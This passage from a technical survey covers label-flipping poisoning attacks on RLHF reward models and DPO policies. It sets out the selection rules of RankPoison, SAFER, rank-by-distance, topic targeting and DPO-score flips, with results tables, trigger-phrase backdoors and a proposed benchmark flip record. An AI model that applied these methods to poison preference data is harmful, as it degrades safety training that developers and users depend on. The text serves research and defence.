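Shen and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in reward models. With 30 percent of the labels flipped at random, the models kept 79 to 95 percent of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved toward one half. They call this robust, which seems generous at the lower end. If a model's best accuracy were 70 percent, keeping 79 percent of it would leave an accuracy of 55 percent, barely better than guessing. The 79 percent figure comes from HH-RLHF, where predictions also lost confidence faster than on most of the other datasets. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that HH-RLHF had more errors to begin with.

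Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error, all spread across every topic, so their finding that the kind hardly matters can't be extended to flips concentrated on particular topics. Their curve does show that the effect of adding errors depends on how many the dataset already contains. The same attack may do little to a dataset with 25 percent errors and much more to one with 40 percent.

### When a flip repairs a label

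On a dataset with errors, some random flips turn a wrong label into a right one. Suppose 25,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong and someone flips 5,000 pairs at random. On average, 3,750 of these had correct labels, which are now wrong, and 1,250 had wrong labels, which are now correct. The number of errors rises by 2,500, from 25 to 27.5 percent. The attacker flipped 5 percent of the labels but added only 2.5 points of error. In general, random flips of a share $b$ raise an error rate $e$ by

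$$b\,(1-2e).$$

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested such a repair by flipping preference labels that looked wrong and retraining the reward model, which then did better on validation data.

An attacker who flips only correct labels would add the full 5 points of error, twice as much as random flips with the same budget, without finding any special weakness in the model. Many selection rules favour pairs with a clear winner, which are the pairs most likely to be labelled correctly. This alone may explain part of a selection rule's advantage over a random control run.

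Wrong labels in the test set hide damage in a similar way. If a reward model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is $e + a(1-2e)$. With 25 percent wrong labels, a perfect reward model scores 75 percent, and a fall in true accuracy from 90 to 80 percent is measured as a fall from 70 to 65 percent.

### Getting cleaner labels

The obvious remedy is to have several people relabel each pair and take the majority. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the majority of three labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single labeller. The gain looks small because the researchers made mistakes too. Under the independent-error model, a single labeller in that study is wrong about 17 percent of the time and a majority of three between 7 and 8 percent. That majority would agree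 with a researcher on 79 percent of pairs, close to the observed 77 percent.

Relabelling a whole dataset this way costs too much, but it matters most for the test set. With 2,000 test pairs, the sampling error in reward accuracy is about one percentage point. A benchmark should keep the pairs on which people remain split and report them separately. Dropping them would make the test cleaner, but also easier than real data. It would also remove the close calls that some attackers look for, as Fu and colleagues did when they flipped pairs with nearly equal overall ratings.

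Alternatively, a known scoring model can label every pair, as Gao and colleagues did. Every label is then correct by definition, and experimenters can add a chosen amount of natural error before the attack. They can run the same attack at 0 and 25 percent error to measure how much its success depends on existing errors. But a model's labels are more consistent than a crowd's and probably easier for another model to learn, so the attack has to overcome an unusually clear signal. Any bias in the scoring model, such as favoring long answers, also becomes part of the ground truth, and nobody will notice it if the same model later grades the policies.

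Human and synthetic labels have different weaknesses, so attacks are worth testing on both. An attack that works only on synthetic labels may matter little in practice.

### The flip record

Better labels don't help if other researchers can't reconstruct the attack. Even careful papers leave doubts about their data. Gao and colleagues say that they used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, but the sizes they give, 161,000 training pairs and 9,000 test pairs, match the whole dataset. A flip record published with every poisoned dataset would settle such questions. It should contain the following:

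| Entry | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | Name, release and a hash of the original file |
| Preparation | Rules for pairing and filtering, with the random seed |
| Flip budget | Number of flips, number of training pairs, and size of any targeted subset |
| Flipped pairs | An identifier for every pair whose labels the attacker swapped |
| Selection rule | The rule, its random seed, and the data and models it used |
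| Splits | Identifiers of all training, validation and test pairs |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character does. Two groups can compare hashes to check whether they started from the same data. Each pair needs its own hash too, because row numbers change when someone filters or shuffles the file. This hash should cover the prompt and both answers in an order that doesn't depend on the label, or flipping the label would change the hash used to track the pair.

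Shen and colleagues removed examples longer than 512 tokens (the word pieces a model reads), counted with each model's own tokenizer, so different models may have trained on different pairs. If an attacker flips 1,000 labels before the filter runs, it will remove some of the flipped examples, and not the same ones for every model. The benchmark should fix one filtered list for all models and let the attacker choose which labels to flip from that list.

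The record should then give the flip budget $K$ as a share of the $N$ pairs that remain for training, not counting ties, where neither response is preferred. Flipping a tie would change nothing, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues leave out the ties in HelpSteer3 when they train reward models. If the attack targets a subset, the record should also give the subset's size. A thousand flips among the harmlessness pairs of HH-RLHF would affect about 2.3 percent of those pairs but only 0.6 percent of the training set.

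The attacker must not see the validation or test pairs. Otherwise the attacker could select flips that happen to lower the test score, and the benchmark would overstate the damage on new prompts. All pairs from one conversation or prompt should also go into the same split, because splitting pairs at random would put closely related pairs in both the training and held-out data. A conversation in HH-RLHF typically contributes about four pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF has nearly four preferences per prompt.

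## Flips chosen by response features or reward scores

An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels has to choose which pairs to flip. The simplest rules rank the pairs by a property of the answers, such as length or topic, or by the scores a reward model gives the answers. Unlike the gradient-based rule of Yang and colleagues, these rules don't calculate how a flip would change training, so they work even with models too large for that calculation.

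### RankPoison

RankPoison, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, aims to make the policy write longer answers. Commercial services charge by the token, so longer answers cost users more. The attacker also wants the answers to stay harmless, because a visible drop in safety would give the attack away. The rule has three steps:

1. Keep only the pairs whose rejected answer is longer than the chosen one. Flipping such a pair rewards length.
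2. Score both answers with a clean reward model $R$, and keep the pairs with the smallest $|R(x,y_l) - R(x,y_w)|$, up to 25 percent of the whole dataset.
3. Flip the remaining pairs with the largest length gap, $\mathrm{len}(y_l) - \mathrm{len}(y_w)$, until the budget of 5 percent runs out.

The second step, the quality filter, keeps the pairs whose flips would disturb the clean reward model least. A flip changes a pair's loss by exactly the reward gap, so in practice these are pairs whose two responses are nearly tied on safety.

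Here is the rule applied to six made-up pairs, with a budget of two flips and a filter that keeps three pairs. The length gap is the rejected answer's length minus the chosen answer's.

| Pair | Length, chosen | Length, rejected | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | Length gap | Reward gap (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 120 | 1.9 | −1.6 | 80 | 3.5 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 2.2 | 0.1 | −30 | 2.1 |
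| C | 50 | 95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.3 |
| D | 70 | 85 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.2 |
| E | 110 | 45 | 0.9 | −1.9 | −65 | 2.8 |
| F | 30 | 100 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 70 | 0.6 |

The first step drops B and E, whose rejected answers are shorter. The filter then drops A, which has the largest reward gap of the four remaining pairs. The rule then flips F and C and leaves D unchanged. Flipping A would have trained the model most strongly toward longer answers, but A's chosen answer is clearly the safer one, and the flip would have raised the loss by 3.5.

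The clean reward model already prefers pair F's rejected answer, so the original label may have been wrong, and the flip may correct it. Because RankPoison uses the absolute value of the reward gap, it treats such a pair the same as one with an equally small gap in the other direction. Some of its flips therefore probably improve the safety labels, which would help to hide the attack.

### What RankPoison did to the policy

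Wang and colleagues used the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF. They give the dataset's size as 330,000, which is larger than the counts other papers report under that name. At that size, 5 percent would be about 16,500 flips. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instruction examples, trained a reward model on the poisoned pairs and then ran PPO. Their random control also flips 5 percent of the pairs, but chooses only from those that pass the first step. In the six-pair example, it would pick two of A, C, D and F.

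The table gives the main results, plus results for two variants of the filter and one defence. "Longer than clean" is the share of prompts on which the policy wrote a longer answer than the clean policy did. The clean reward score is the average score that the clean reward model gives the policy's answers. An answer counts as harmful if BeaverDam-7B, a public classifier, labels it unsafe.

| Run | Average length (tokens) | Longer than clean | Reward accuracy on safety | Clean reward score | Harmful answers |
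|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 69.92% | 2.54 | 7.41% |
| Random control | 73.5 | 57.09% | 69.86% | 2.26 | 13.65% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.10% | 68.95% | 2.69 | 9.90% |
| RankPoison without the quality filter | 116.1 | 82.41% | 65.76% | 2.10 | 16.67% |
| RankPoison with BeaverDam-7B as the filter | 90.8 | 75.72% | 65.40% | 2.76 | 8.31% |
| RankPoison, then a loss filter | 76.8 | 65.31% | 69.93% | 2.36 | 11.96% |

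RankPoison made answers 22.5 tokens longer on average, and the random control made them 10.4 tokens longer. Nearly half of the effect therefore comes from the first step, which both share. Flips drawn from the whole dataset would probably have lengthened answers much less, so the rule would have looked more effective against that control.

Surface features such as length are an easy target. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' reliance on them to skewed training pairs. In its tests, which isolated one such feature at a time, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. In the RankPoison experiment, the poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in 50.2 percent of test pairs, compared with 41.5 percent for the clean model. The attack thus removed a preference for short answers without creating one for long answers, and that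 was enough to make the policy's answers a third longer.

The attacked model's share of harmful answers is a third higher than the clean policy's. Wang and colleagues say that the attacked model keeps good safety performance, but on this measure that is true only in comparison with the random control. The clean reward score rises from 2.54 to 2.69, which suggests slightly safer answers. A benchmark that reported only one of these measures could therefore conclude that the attack makes the model less safe or slightly safer, depending on the measure.

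The filter made the answers safer but cut their added length by more than half. Without it, the answers grew by 53 tokens instead of 22.5, and 16.67 percent of them were harmful, more than under the random control.

An attacker may not have a clean reward model, so Wang and colleagues also ran the filter with BeaverDam-7B's harmfulness scores. The attack worked slightly better, with longer answers and fewer harmful ones. However, BeaverDam-7B also graded the final answers, and flips that it scores as harmless may well lead to answers that it scores as harmless. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the clean reward model, which was not used to choose these flips, also scored the answers slightly higher than those from the original filter. The poisoned reward model's safety accuracy fell by 4.5 points, compared with one point under the original filter.

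### Other budgets, models and datasets

The attack needs a fairly large budget. Wang and colleagues tried budgets from 1 to 20 percent and found that 1 percent was too little for either RankPoison or the random control, since neither policy wrote longer answers than the clean one on more than half the prompts. That threshold is strict because answers of equal length count as failures, and a policy can miss it even if its answers are longer on average. In another experiment, the control's answers were longer than the clean ones on average but longer on only 45.9 percent of prompts.

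RankPoison's effect on length shrank as the flip budget rose above 5 percent. The filter still kept only 25 percent of the dataset, so a 20 percent budget meant flipping four of every five pairs that passed, including many with small length gaps. The decline comes from that filter setting and doesn't show that extra flips stop working.

The ranking held up elsewhere, but the size of the advantage varied:

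| Setting | Longer than clean, random control | Longer than clean, RankPoison | Harmful answers: clean, control, RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 57.09% | 73.10% | 7.41%, 13.65%, 9.90% |
| LLaMA-13B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.92% | 73.69% | 4.71%, 12.11%, 5.37% |
| LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | 42.74% | 69.11% | 20.75%, 27.81%, 20.42% |
| OPT-6.7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 43.59% | 50.20% | not reported for the attacks |

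On HH-RLHF, the control barely changed the average length (42.5 tokens versus 42.3), while RankPoison raised it to 55.1. On another dataset, the control accounted for nearly half the effect. OPT-6.7B was a poor test of safety because 41 percent of its answers were harmful even after clean training.

The first results use greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks the most likely next token. With random sampling, RankPoison's answers were longer than the clean ones on 70.87 percent of prompts, while the control's were longer on 59.84 percent. Longer PPO training strengthened the attack and also made the answers less harmful. Longer reward-model training had a less regular effect. The reward model trained for one epoch favoured long answers most, but the policy trained with it produced the shortest ones.

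Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare the attacked policy's answers with the clean policy's. It rated the attacked policy as more helpful on 17.8 percent of questions and less helpful on 11.6 percent. The grading prompt specifies "helpfulness and level of detail", so GPT-4 may have favored the attacked policy's answers because the attack makes them longer. In a combined test, GPT-4 judged 47.8 percent of RankPoison's answers to be both longer than the clean answer and as harmless, compared with 31.9 percent of the control's.

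The method can also target surface features other than length. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5 percent of the pairs toward answers with more exclamation marks, the marks appeared at a rate of 76.3 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the clean policy. They report no random control for this version.

### The trigger variant and the loss filter

In the trigger variant, the first step also requires the prompt to contain a common question word. Fewer than 25 percent of prompts contain it, so with a budget of 5 percent of the dataset, the attack flips more than a fifth of the pairs with that word. Wang and colleagues tightened the quality filter to 10 percent of the dataset for this attack.

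The attack lengthened answers most on prompts with the word, but it also affected prompts without it, which the attacker hadn't targeted. Answers to prompts with the word grew from 65.3 to 80.8 tokens, and 70.15 percent were longer than the clean policy's. Answers to other prompts grew from 62.3 to 71.1 tokens, more than half as large an increase, and 54.37 percent were longer than the clean policy's. The share of harmful answers rose more on the other prompts, from 8.5 to 14.3 percent, than on prompts with the word, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.6 percent.

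Tests of the reward model gave almost no sign of this. Without the word, it scored the longer answer higher about as often as the clean model did, and its safety accuracy was slightly higher. The effect of the flips was largely limited to one kind of prompt in the reward model, but not in the policy.

Wang and colleagues tested one defence that removes the 5 percent of training pairs with the highest loss and retrains on the rest. RankPoison's second step picks flips that raise the loss very little, so many of them should survive this filter. The defence still reduced the added length from 22.5 to 13.7 tokens, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.90 to 11.96 percent.

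This is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't count how many of the removed pairs were flipped, which a record of the flips would show. They also don't apply the filter to clean data. Some unflipped pairs, especially unusual ones, also have a high loss, and removing them may make a model less safe whether or not anyone has attacked the data.

### Flips near a target answer

A reward model can also help an attacker promote one particular answer. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes rules for this called rank-by-distance. The attacker picks a target answer $c$ and flips the $B$ pairs whose rejected answer $y_l$ is closest to it. One version measures closeness as the difference in reward, $|R(c) - R(y_l)|$, under a clean reward model. Another uses the distance between the two answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers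 the reward model computes to represent each text.

They tested the rules on a LLaMA-7B reward model and the 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They chose the answers that the clean reward model scored lowest as targets. Flipping 0.3 percent of the pairs, about 90, made the poisoned model rank the target above other answers nearly every time, while barely changing its overall accuracy. The two versions did about equally well.

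The clean policy picked a randomly chosen target less than 1 percent of the time. PPO on the poisoned reward model raised that rate to 93 percent with 1 percent of pairs flipped and to 99 percent with 5 percent flipped. These language-model experiments were run only once each because they required so much computing.

The two attacks' budgets reflect the difficulty of their goals at least as much as the quality of their selection rules, so RankPoison's failure at 1 percent doesn't make it the weaker rule. The dataset contains many identical or nearly identical answers, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a few dozen flips can reverse much of the evidence about one of them. RankPoison's goal of making answers longer in general is much broader.

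### SAFER and the features inside a reward model

RankPoison uses reward scores to avoid clear-cut pairs. The opposite strategy is to flip the pairs with the largest reward gap in favour of the chosen answer. Applied to the six made-up pairs, this reward-based rule would flip A and E, neither of which RankPoison picks. (The oracle attacker of Rando and Tramèr likewise uses a clean reward model to find the most useful pairs to poison.)

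One answer may get a much higher reward than another because it is safer, clearer or more relevant, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie et al., 2025) tries to separate safety from the other reasons using the reward model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while reading an answer. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 64 out of 16,384 at a time. A single feature often matches a recognisable theme, such as refusing to give illegal advice.

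In the version revised in early 2026, the method begins with a clean reward model trained on about 102,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The autoencoder learns first from 100 million tokens of web text and then from the preference pairs, where it sees only the last token of each sentence. Each feature $i$ then gets a contrast score,

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

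where $h_i^+$ is the feature's total activation over all chosen answers and $h_i^-$ its total over all rejected ones. The constant $C$, the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores.

GPT-4o reads examples of the features with the largest positive or negative scores and rates how strongly each relates to safety. Shi and colleagues keep the 32 features with the top rating of 5. On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave identical ratings more than 80 percent of the time.

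The last step scores the pairs. Let $\Phi(y)$ be the activation of the features with positive contrast in an answer minus that of the features with negative contrast. A pair's score is

$$\frac{\Phi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Phi(y_l)}{|y_l|},$$

with $|y|$ for the answer's length in tokens. The attacker flips the pairs with the highest scores. For example, a 20-token refusal with $\Phi = 60$ contributes 3 to its pair's score, while a 60-token refusal with the same total contributes only 1. The rule may therefore favour pairs with short refusals, and flipping those could teach the model to prefer longer answers as well as less safe ones. The paper's tables don't include answer lengths, so this remains a guess.

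A feature's sign depends only on whether it is more active in chosen or rejected answers. The top-ranked feature has a contrast of 0.59 and so counts toward safety, although GPT-4o describes it as capturing harmful content. This may be because refusals often name what they refuse. The features evidently separate chosen from rejected answers, but their descriptions are only a rough guide to what the attack changes.

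There is some evidence that a feature can influence the reward directly. When Shi and colleagues multiplied one safety feature's activation by five, the scores of chosen answers rose by 1.04 on average in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs.

### Random, reward-based and feature-based flips compared

Shi and colleagues flipped the same share of pairs under each of the three rules and trained new reward models on the resulting data. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, in that order, for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters; guessing would score 50.

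| Model | Flipped pairs | Random | Reward-based | Feature-based (SAFER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, clean: 92.3 / 89.4 | 0.5% | 93.2 / 91.9 | 89.9 / 88.8 | 83.1 / 89.1 |
| | 1% | 91.9 / 89.9 | 86.1 / 79.6 | 79.7 / 89.1 |
| | 2.5% | 92.0 / 88.3 | 82.0 / 63.7 | 78.1 / 87.7 |
| | 5% | 92.8 / 84.1 | 77.7 / 57.5 | 71.8 / 91.3 |
| 3B, clean: 94.9 / 89.1 | 0.5% | 94.7 / 90.2 | 93.2 / 86.6 | 86.9 / 90.8 |
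| | 1% | 94.5 / 91.9 | 93.0 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 91.1 |
| | 2.5% | 93.9 / 89.1 | 87.8 / 69.3 | 82.2 / 90.8 |
| | 5% | 93.9 / 84.6 | 81.1 / 54.5 | 75.1 / 90.5 |

Random flips barely affected safety. Feature-based flips lowered it by 8 to 9 points at a budget of 0.5 percent, or about 510 pairs. Matching that drop with the reward-based rule took roughly four times as many flips for the smaller model and nearly six times as many for the larger one.

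The rules differ even more clearly in their effect on chat accuracy. At a 5 percent budget, reward-based flips reduced it almost to chance, probably because the largest reward gaps reflect general quality as well as safety. Feature-based flips barely changed it. Random flips lowered it by around 5 points, though Shi and colleagues describe the random rule's effect as minimal.

Small differences in the table mean little because sampling error alone is about one point for safety, which has 740 pairs in RewardBench, and between one and two points for chat, which has only 358. The rise in chat accuracy from 89.4 to 91.3 after feature-based flips is therefore not evidence of improvement. The chat results are also limited evidence that the attack does no other damage, because Shi and colleagues don't report results for RewardBench's harder chat comparisons or reasoning problems.

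Details of the method changed the outcome almost as much as the choice of rule. With 5 percent of pairs flipped, safety accuracy was 80.1 using features from an earlier layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, 63.4 using a later layer, and 71.8 using the published setting. The published setting was the most damaging at 0.5 percent but one of the milder ones at 5 percent, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another.

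Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs directly, without the reward model's activations. Flipping 5 percent of the pairs by these scores left safety at 91.9 and lowered chat to 76.8. This result may depend more on how they asked for the scores than on what a language model can detect in the text, so it may be weaker evidence for using activations than it appears.

The same ranking can help a defender. Removing the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. In some low-scoring pairs, the chosen answer looks less safe than the rejected one.

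Shi and colleagues tested only reward models and trained no policy on them, so nobody knows whether a 20-point loss on RewardBench would make a policy give more harmful answers. In the RankPoison experiment, the random control lowered the reward model's safety accuracy by less than a tenth of a point but nearly doubled the policy's share of harmful answers, so the size of a reward model's accuracy loss may not reliably predict how harmful the policy becomes.

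### Flipping a topic

Entezami and Naseh choose their flips with a text classifier instead of a reward model. Their tampered training platform flips a random selection of the pairs that the classifier flags. The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that they fine-tuned to recognise hate speech in six categories, such as race, religion and age. It was 93 percent accurate, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.83.

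The training set comes from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and has 1,548 pairs that the classifier flagged and 4,644 drawn at random. The attack rates of 25 to 100 percent mean 387 to 1,548 flips, or 6.25 to 25 percent of the whole set. Even 6.25 percent is more than the 5 percent that most other attacks use.

| Flips | Share of topic pairs | Share of all pairs | Reward accuracy, DistilBERT | Reward accuracy, GPT-2 |
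|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 387 | 25% | 6.25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 774 | 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 1,161 | 75% | 18.75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 1,548 | 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

These drops look small for such large budgets because the accuracy covers the whole HH-RLHF test set, most of which has nothing to do with the topic. If one test pair in ten concerned hate speech and the attack reversed the model's judgement on those pairs, from 66 to 34 percent correct, total accuracy would fall by only about 3 points. Tests of topic-targeted attacks therefore need to report accuracy on the topic separately.

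Entezami and Naseh plotted the rewards that clean and poisoned models gave to 1,284 hate-related samples. The poisoned models gave higher rewards, which they take as a sign that these models encourage such content. The higher rewards don't show this, because separately trained reward models have no common zero point.

Their policy test avoids this problem by grading all the policies with one clean reward model. They trained three sizes of GPT-2, from 117 to 762 million parameters, with PPO for one epoch. Policies trained on poisoned reward models generally scored lower, most consistently when the platform had flipped every topic pair, but with the largest GPT-2 the scores moved toward zero. They plot the score distributions without giving averages, and they ran no control that flips 1,548 pairs regardless of topic, so the experiment can't show how much the targeting adds to the effect of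 flipping that many pairs.

### What the attacker has to know

The rules require very different access to the data and to other models:

| Rule | Needs the labels | Models used to choose the flips | Needs a model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-targeted | No, it swaps whatever it finds | Topic classifier | No |
| RankPoison | Yes | Clean reward model or public safety classifier | No |
| Reward-based | Yes | Clean reward model | No |
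| Rank-by-distance | Yes | Clean reward model | Only in the embedding version |
| SAFER | Yes | Clean reward model, autoencoder and GPT-4o | Yes |

All of them also need the text of the answers. An attacker who has the labelled pairs can train a clean reward model on them, so meeting the requirements in the third column mostly takes computing power. Even for SAFER, training the autoencoder and extracting its features took only about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

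It may also be possible to choose flips by feature without any reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between two answers' embeddings from a public embedding model. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers, they found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. They relabelled harmful examples that this feature picked out, and the resulting reward model's safety score rose by 37 percent with no loss of general performance. They did this to repair the data, but the operation is the same as in SAFER. Nobody has shown that flipping labels to make a reward model less safe would work as well, though an attacker would need only the text and labels to try it.

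How much of the dataset the attacker can read matters more than any of these models. RankPoison assumes the attacker can rank the entire dataset and flip the best 5 percent, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors split the pairs equally, each would see 2.5 percent of them. An annotator with that share could be as selective as RankPoison only by flipping 5 percent of it, or 0.125 percent of the dataset, far below the 1 percent at which RankPoison failed. To flip more, the annotator would have to accept lower-ranked pairs.

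Wu and colleagues already separate an attacker's knowledge of the design of the model in training from their knowledge of the dataset. An attacker may see the whole dataset or only a part, and in the second case can change only that part. A benchmark should make the same distinction and report what the attacker knows beside the flip budget. A 5% budget with the whole dataset visible describes an attack by different people than a 5% budget limited to the attacker's own annotations, and a developer who vets annotators but downloads public datasets needs to know which result applies.

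The same entry should name every model used to choose the flips and the data it was trained on. SAFER's scoring model and victim models come from the same Llama family and are trained on the same pairs, which gives the attacker close to the best possible conditions. If one of the models used to choose the flips also grades the result, as BeaverDam-7B did for RankPoison, the benchmark should repeat the grading with a model that was not used in the attack.

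## Flips chosen by their effect on training

RankPoison, SAFER and topic flipping pick pairs by what the answers contain or how a reward model scores them. An attacker who knows how the victim will train can instead estimate how much each flip would change the trained model and flip the pairs that would change it most.

### Selection by DPO score

Pathmanathan and colleagues published the simplest estimate of this kind in 2024. The attacker first trains a clean policy with DPO on the unflipped data. For every pair, the attacker then computes the implicit reward gap under that policy,

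$$s = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l),$$

and flips the pairs with the highest values. This gap is the DPO score. It is high where the clean policy agrees most strongly with the label, and since a flip raises a pair's loss by exactly the gap, these are the flips that raise the clean policy's loss the most. The rule is the DPO counterpart of flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps. It needs no gradients, only the probabilities of both answers under the clean policy and the reference model. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can reach larger values, and the rule may favour pairs that contain them.

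The experiments used the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, three models with about 7 billion parameters each, and a beta of 0.1. In the main experiments, every flip came with a trigger phrase at the end of the prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues graded the answers to 200 test prompts in two ways. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers from 1 to 5, and a clean scoring model measured how much worse a model's answers became when the trigger was present. The table gives the results after five epochs, with random flips first in each cell and flips selected by DPO score second. Higher numbers mean more harm.

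| Flip budget | Flips (approx.) | Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Llama 2, loss of clean reward | Mistral, loss of clean reward | Gemma, loss of clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 / 2.28 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.08 | – |
| 0.5% | 213 | 2.26 / 3.42 | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 / 3.46 | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
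| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that flipping a selected 0.5 percent of labels does about as much harm as flipping 4 or 5 percent at random. GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 support this, at 3.42 for the selected flips and 3.43 for 4 percent random flips. The clean reward supports it less well, because on Mistral and Gemma the selected 0.5 percent did only about half as much harm as a random 4 percent. On all three models, flipping a selected 1 percent matched or nearly matched a random 4 percent, so it is safer to say that selection reduces the number of flips needed fourfold than eightfold.

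The advantage of selected flips also depends on how long the model trains. After two epochs, Llama 2 with 0.5 percent selected flips had a GPT-4 rating of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random flips. The tables have no error bars, and random flips got a lower GPT-4 rating at 5 percent than at 4 percent, so small differences are weak evidence.

The 0.5 percent figure applies only to triggered flips. Without a trigger, 25 percent of the pairs, chosen by DPO score, had to be flipped to have about the same effect on Mistral as flipping 50 percent at random. That is more than 10,000 pairs, or fifty times the 0.5 percent figure, and Pathmanathan and colleagues call it impractical.

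Flipping half the labels at random is also an odd baseline, because it leaves the labels with no information. A model trained on them has mostly failed to learn the safety preference. The 25 percent result therefore suggests that selected flips can cancel safety training with half as many flips as random selection, but it doesn't show that they can teach a model to prefer harmful answers.

### Gradients, diversity and other models' choices

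Two refinements of the DPO score brought no improvement. In the first, gradient projection, the attacker computes each pair's gradient under the clean policy, averages the gradients, and flips the pairs whose gradients extend furthest along the average. To keep the computation manageable, Pathmanathan and colleagues used only the gradients of LoRA adapters, the small set of added weights that they trained, and compressed these gradients with random projections that roughly preserve the angles between them.

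Gradient projection worked better than random selection but worse than the DPO score. Combining it with the DPO score was also less effective than using the DPO score alone. For Mistral, the attacker took the top 5 percent of pairs by DPO score, then used gradient projection to select pairs from that group equal to 1 percent of the dataset. Clean reward fell by 2.82 after five epochs, compared with 4.57 when the attacker used the top 1 percent by DPO score alone.

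The second refinement spreads the flips over different topics, in case the top-scoring pairs all concern the same kind of harm. The attacker groups the high-scoring pairs by the meaning of their prompts and draws evenly from each group. This apparently made no difference. With ten groups, clean reward fell by 1.73 at a budget of 0.5 percent and by 4.35 at 1 percent, compared with 1.62 and 4.57 without grouping.

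The selected pairs differ greatly between models. Among the top 0.5 percent, Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Two random selections of that size would share about 0.5 percent, so the overlap between Mistral and Gemma is far above chance. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model could choose flips with a similar open model, but they compared only the lists of pairs and did not train one model on flips chosen for another. A benchmark that distributes a fixed set of DPO-score flips would therefore favour some models over others, and its flip record has to include the name of the model used to compute the scores.

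### A flip pushes with constant force

Yang and colleagues put such selection rules on a mathematical footing for log-linear policies. With $\psi(x,y)$ for the fixed list of an answer's features and $\theta$ for the weights that the policy learns, such a policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta\big).$$

Let $\Delta\psi = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. The normalising constant cancels, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO, and the implicit reward gap becomes

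$$t = \beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

With the correct label, the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(t)$ and its gradient is $-\sigma(-t)\,\beta\Delta\psi$. With the flipped label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-t)$ and the gradient is $+\sigma(t)\,\beta\Delta\psi$. Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives

$$\big(\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)\big)\,\beta\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi,$$

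because the two sigmoids always add up to one. The current weights $\theta$ have dropped out. A flip changes the gradient by the same vector at the first step of training and at the last.

The same result follows more quickly from the fact that a flip adds exactly $t$ to the loss. In a log-linear policy, $t$ is a linear function of the weights, so its slope is constant. In the one-dimensional basil example, the flip changed the slope of the loss from −0.12 to +0.88, a difference of 1.

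### Reaching a target with the fewest flips

Write $v_i = \beta\Delta\psi_i$ for the shift that comes from flipping pair $i$. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ to the DPO loss, which guarantees that it has a single minimum, and training ends where the gradient is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target. After the attacker flips a set $F$ of pairs, the gradient there is $g^\dagger + \sum_{i\in F} v_i$. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when

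$$\sum_{i \in F} v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

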